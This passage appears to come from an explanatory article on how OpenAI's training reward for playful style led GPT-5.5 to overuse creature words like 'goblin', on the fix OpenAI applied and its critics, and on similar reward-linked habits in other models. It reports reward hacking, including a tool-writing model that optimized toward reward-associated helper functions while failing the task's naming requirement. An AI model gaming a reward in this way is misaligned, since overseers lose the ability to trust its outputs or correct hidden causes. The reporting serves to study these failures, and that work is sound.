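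GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it used creature words more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI attributes this to a loop in the training data. A reward for playful style also rewards some replies that happen to contain a verbal tic, so the model uses the tic more often in the replies it writes during training. Developers then use some of these replies for supervised fine-tuning, which makes the tic more common still. When OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, it found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. It also identified mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

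Removing the reward doesn't undo the loop. Suppose 2 per cent of a model's replies contain a tic, and the reward makes those replies twice as likely to enter the next set of examples. About 4 per cent of the examples then contain it. If the next model copies that rate and the selection happens again, the share rises to nearly 8 per cent. If the developers then remove the reward, the share stops rising, but nearly 8 per cent of the model's replies still contain the tic, and so will any examples drawn from them, so the data has to be filtered as well. OpenAI hasn't said how it chose which replies to reuse, so the real rate of growth is unknown.

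GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI had found the cause. It could therefore have picked up the habit from its fine-tuning data even if the Nerdy reward wasn't used in its training. OpenAI doesn't say whether it was, so the data may be only part of the explanation.

### The repair and its critics

OpenAI removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered training data containing creature words. These steps came too late for GPT-5.5, so the company added an instruction to that model's prompt in Codex. The instruction, quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, forbids talk of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and other creatures unless they are clearly relevant to the user's query.

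Critics on an AI safety forum called the repair superficial. They argued that OpenAI poorly understands how its rewards combine to shape a model, and that developers might not get the chance to reverse such a mistake in a more capable system. The instruction in Codex is open to this criticism because it suppresses the words but leaves the model's tendency in place. Removing the reward and filtering the data go further, because they act on the causes that OpenAI identified. But a filter for known words can only catch tics that someone has already noticed. Baldo and colleagues saw a similar limit in their counselling experiment. Replies opening with "Okay" multiplied as fast with evolving penalties as without them, until one of the penalties explicitly covered the habit.

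OpenAI says the investigation also gave its researchers new tools for auditing a model's behaviour and fixing the causes of problems. Such tools would answer the criticism better than any list of creatures, but OpenAI's account does not describe them or give figures for a model trained entirely after the repair.

### What outsiders could check

Outsiders could confirm some of the goblin story. Arena, a site that collects people's comparisons of language models, said it saw the rise in creature words in its own traffic, where it had not told the models to avoid them. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* reports that the Codex instruction appeared in code OpenAI had posted online.

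Simple experiments on the finished models were less useful. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* asked five GPT models, ten times each, to name a creature beginning with G. Without a system prompt, GPT-5.2 answered "goblin" five times and GPT-5.5 never did, although goblins were more of a problem in GPT-5.5. It concluded that human feedback was an unlikely cause because its effects should have shown up in such tests. OpenAI's account, published soon afterwards, attributed the problem to a reward. A model that tends to use goblins in metaphors may not name one when asked for a single word, so the test results were weak evidence about the cause.

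The claims about causes depend on records that only OpenAI holds. Its staff could compare reward scores on outputs for the same task and search the training data, but they also chose which rewards to audit and which results to publish. An outside auditor with the same records could recalculate the 76.2 per cent figure, examine the datasets where the reward did not favour creatures, and check whether other rewards had similar biases.

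The two cases also can't show how often training produces such faults. OpenAI investigated both after users complained, and a fault that pleases users, or that only a few of them encounter, is less likely to be investigated.

### Later reports of similar habits

Reports from later in 2026 describe other habits, some in models from other developers. *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) has the clearest link to a reward. It describes training a model to write small programs as tools for answering questions. Early in training, programs built from several helper functions earned high rewards. At the sixth step, the model wrote elaborate helpers, but none of the functions had the name that the tool's description required, so the tools failed. The researchers think the model had learned to associate helper functions with reward. The fault barely showed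 in the total reward, and they found it by tracking mismatched names separately. They recommend checking such requirements with fixed rules instead of a language-model judge.

Studies of published models find many habits of style. Dolan (2026), in *One of AI's most annoying writing habits has a 2,000-year-old history*, describes a preprint on the figure of speech in which a writer makes a plain statement and immediately replaces it with a grander one. Language models appear to overuse it in some genres and underuse it in others. A reward that simply favoured the figure would not easily explain this pattern. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) finds that leading models overuse rare word sequences and nouns turned into verbs, though the models differ notably. Counts like these can establish that a habit exists, but tracing it to a particular reward requires records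 like those OpenAI searched in the goblin case.

Some new habits in models may have little to do with rewards for those habits. TechSpot's *Newer AI models are swearing more, and it usually means they're failing* (2026) covers a November report by the analysis firm Vals, which found more swearing in models trained after July 2026. Of the 102 models it assessed, 88 never swore, but MiMo V2.6 Pro, from the Chinese company Xiaomi, swore in more than 8 per cent of its transcripts. The swearing appeared almost entirely in the reasoning that models write before an answer, and attempts that contained it succeeded 12 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent overall. Connor Frank, who wrote the report, doesn't fully understand the cause, but he suspects that developers now train models on harder problems, where the models get stuck more often and fall back on the frustrated language that people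 use when they are stuck.
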